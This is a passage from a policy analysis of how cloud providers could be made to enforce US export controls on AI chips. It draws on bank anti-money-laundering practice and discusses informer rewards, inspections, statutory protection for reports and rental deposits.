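Compliance itself takes a small share of a bank's operating expenses, though the share is larger at small banks. The Government Accountability Office studied 11 banks and found that anti-money-laundering work took about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the three smallest in 2018, and less than 1 per cent at the three largest.

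Heavy penalties also encourage banks to report too much. A bank that misses a real criminal may pay a large fine, while an unnecessary report takes only staff time. If a report cost a cloud provider $5,000 to prepare and missing a real violator cost it $50 million, it would save money on average by reporting any customer whose chance of being guilty was above one in 10,000. US banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a survey of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, their lobby group, the police followed up only about 4 per cent of the typical bank's reports. That figure probably understates the reports' usefulness, since investigators can search them without contacting the bank.

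Cloud providers would have far fewer large customers to report. A provider with 200 of them could report every one without overwhelming an agency, as long as it filed one report per customer rather than one per alert. That would no longer hold if the threshold were low or if, as Interconnected recommended, providers automatically reported each new customer that suddenly started using AI chips.

Some banks respond to the risk of a fine by refusing whole classes of customer. In 2015, after its regulator criticised its controls, Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of firms that sent money to Somalia. It had handled most such transfers from the United States, and most of the people sending the money were supporting relatives. A bank has little reason to examine such customers one by one when the fees are small and the possible fine is large. The sellers who now turn away any neocloud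 with Chinese tenants are making the same calculation, which hurts legitimate tenants.

### Preferred access and common rules

A government or a chip maker could reward honest providers with earlier access to scarce chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included such a scheme. A company with "universal" status could have built data centres across much of the world under a single authorisation. In return, it would have had to report to BIS and keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

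Early access to chips is valuable during a shortage. Getting 10,000 H100s six months early brings in about $118 million in rent. In a slump, early access is worth almost nothing because anyone can buy chips. A new government can also easily take it away, as the Trump administration showed when it dropped the Diffusion Rule. A company that had spent money on qualifying would be slow to do so again. Nvidia's partner status could survive an election, but it would also lose much of its value in a slump.

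Common rules last better when demand falls, because if every provider has to check its customers, none can win business by promising not to. Such rules also favour large companies over small ones unless the threshold is high, and Interconnected noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted the idea of these checks. Rules that Congress writes into statute are harder to abandon than an agency's regulations, but officials can still decline to enforce them.

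Providers could do part of the enforcement through their contracts. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes how regulators already require firms to reserve the right to inspect their business partners and to punish those that break the rules. This helps an agency with few staff, but it also gives unelected private companies a good deal of power. Van Loo warns that a badly designed scheme would leave that power unaccountable.

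### Protection for reports and rewards for informers

A provider that reports a customer may have to defend a lawsuit for breach of confidence. Banks have statutory protection against such claims, though courts disagree about whether a bank must have acted in good faith. A compute law should require good faith, because a hyperscaler might otherwise report a rival developer to cause trouble. The law should also protect a provider that keeps serving a suspect at the written request of investigators who want to watch the suspect, a protection banks have had since 2021.

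None of this replaces lost rent, so in a slump a protected provider may still prefer not to know. But statutory protection costs the government nothing to maintain, and a new administration can't withdraw it without Congress.

Providers also need a reason to report their own mistakes. Exyte, a German engineering company, told BIS about unlicensed transfers in China of goods worth $2.85 million. It paid a penalty of $1.5 million, when the maximum was more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). If BIS always imposed the maximum on companies it caught, a company could expect to save money by confessing on those terms only if it thought it had at least a 26 per cent chance of being caught.

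Employees can raise the chance that a provider is caught, because they see records that inspectors don't. People who report money laundering or sanctions violations in the United States can receive 10 to 30 per cent of a penalty above $1 million. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would create a similar scheme for export violations. The reward on the Applied Materials fine would have been between $25 million and $76 million. If rewards raised the chance of being caught from 10 to 20 per cent, the expected fine in the $1 billion example would double to $400 million, more than the provider's profit. Rewards should work at least as well in a slump, because companies then dismiss staff who know what happened.

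Rewards of this kind depend on the government collecting a penalty, so an informer can end up with nothing if an administration doesn't want to pursue the company. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, written by a law firm that represents informers, mentions a partial exception. Under the False Claims Act, private citizens can sue on the government's behalf over money owed to it, including unpaid tariffs. Such a suit might work against a company that evaded the 25 per cent duty on H200s bound for China, but it would rarely help with an illegal rental, where no money is owed.

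### Back-checks, elections and deposits

Back-checks raise the chance of being caught without relying on anyone to come forward, and the Gujarat trial suggests that they can improve reporting as part of a wider reform. In the model, with a fine of twice the rent and a 30 per cent margin, inspectors who always recognised a violation would have to visit roughly 15 per cent of providers a year, chosen at random, to make violations unprofitable. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, they would have to visit about 43 per cent. An inspection rate that was only just high enough when demand was strong would therefore be too low when demand fell. If inspectors missed half of the violations, they would need twice as many visits.

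Public inspections also depend on the budget. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more cases than they could handle. He asked for enforcement funding to rise from $122 million to $301 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026). He also said that too many companies had treated export controls as "a cost of doing business". Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, the year the presidency changed hands, and could fall as quickly under another administration.

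But a provider shouldn't rely on lenient enforcement, because the government generally has five years to bring a civil export case. A company that breaks the rules under a lenient administration may have to answer to a stricter one. This makes long contracts useful in one respect, since a provider signing for seven years can't know who will be enforcing the law when the contract ends.

Providers can also use their contracts to protect themselves against lost rent. Greenberg Traurig advise operators to reserve the right to end a lease if the tenant breaks US law, and preferably to demand the remaining rent at once. A shell company would ignore the bill, so the provider would need some of the money in advance. If the chips stood idle for six months and then rented for half the price, a deposit of six months' rent would reduce the cost of refusing from $675 million to $175 million. The existing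 maximum fine, which has an expected cost of $200 million, would then be just enough to make refusing the cheaper choice.

The provider should keep the deposit only if an arbitrator agrees that the customer broke the law. Otherwise, the provider could profit from false accusations. Customers could also refuse to pay a deposit in a slump, when providers are competing for business, unless the law required every provider to ask for one.
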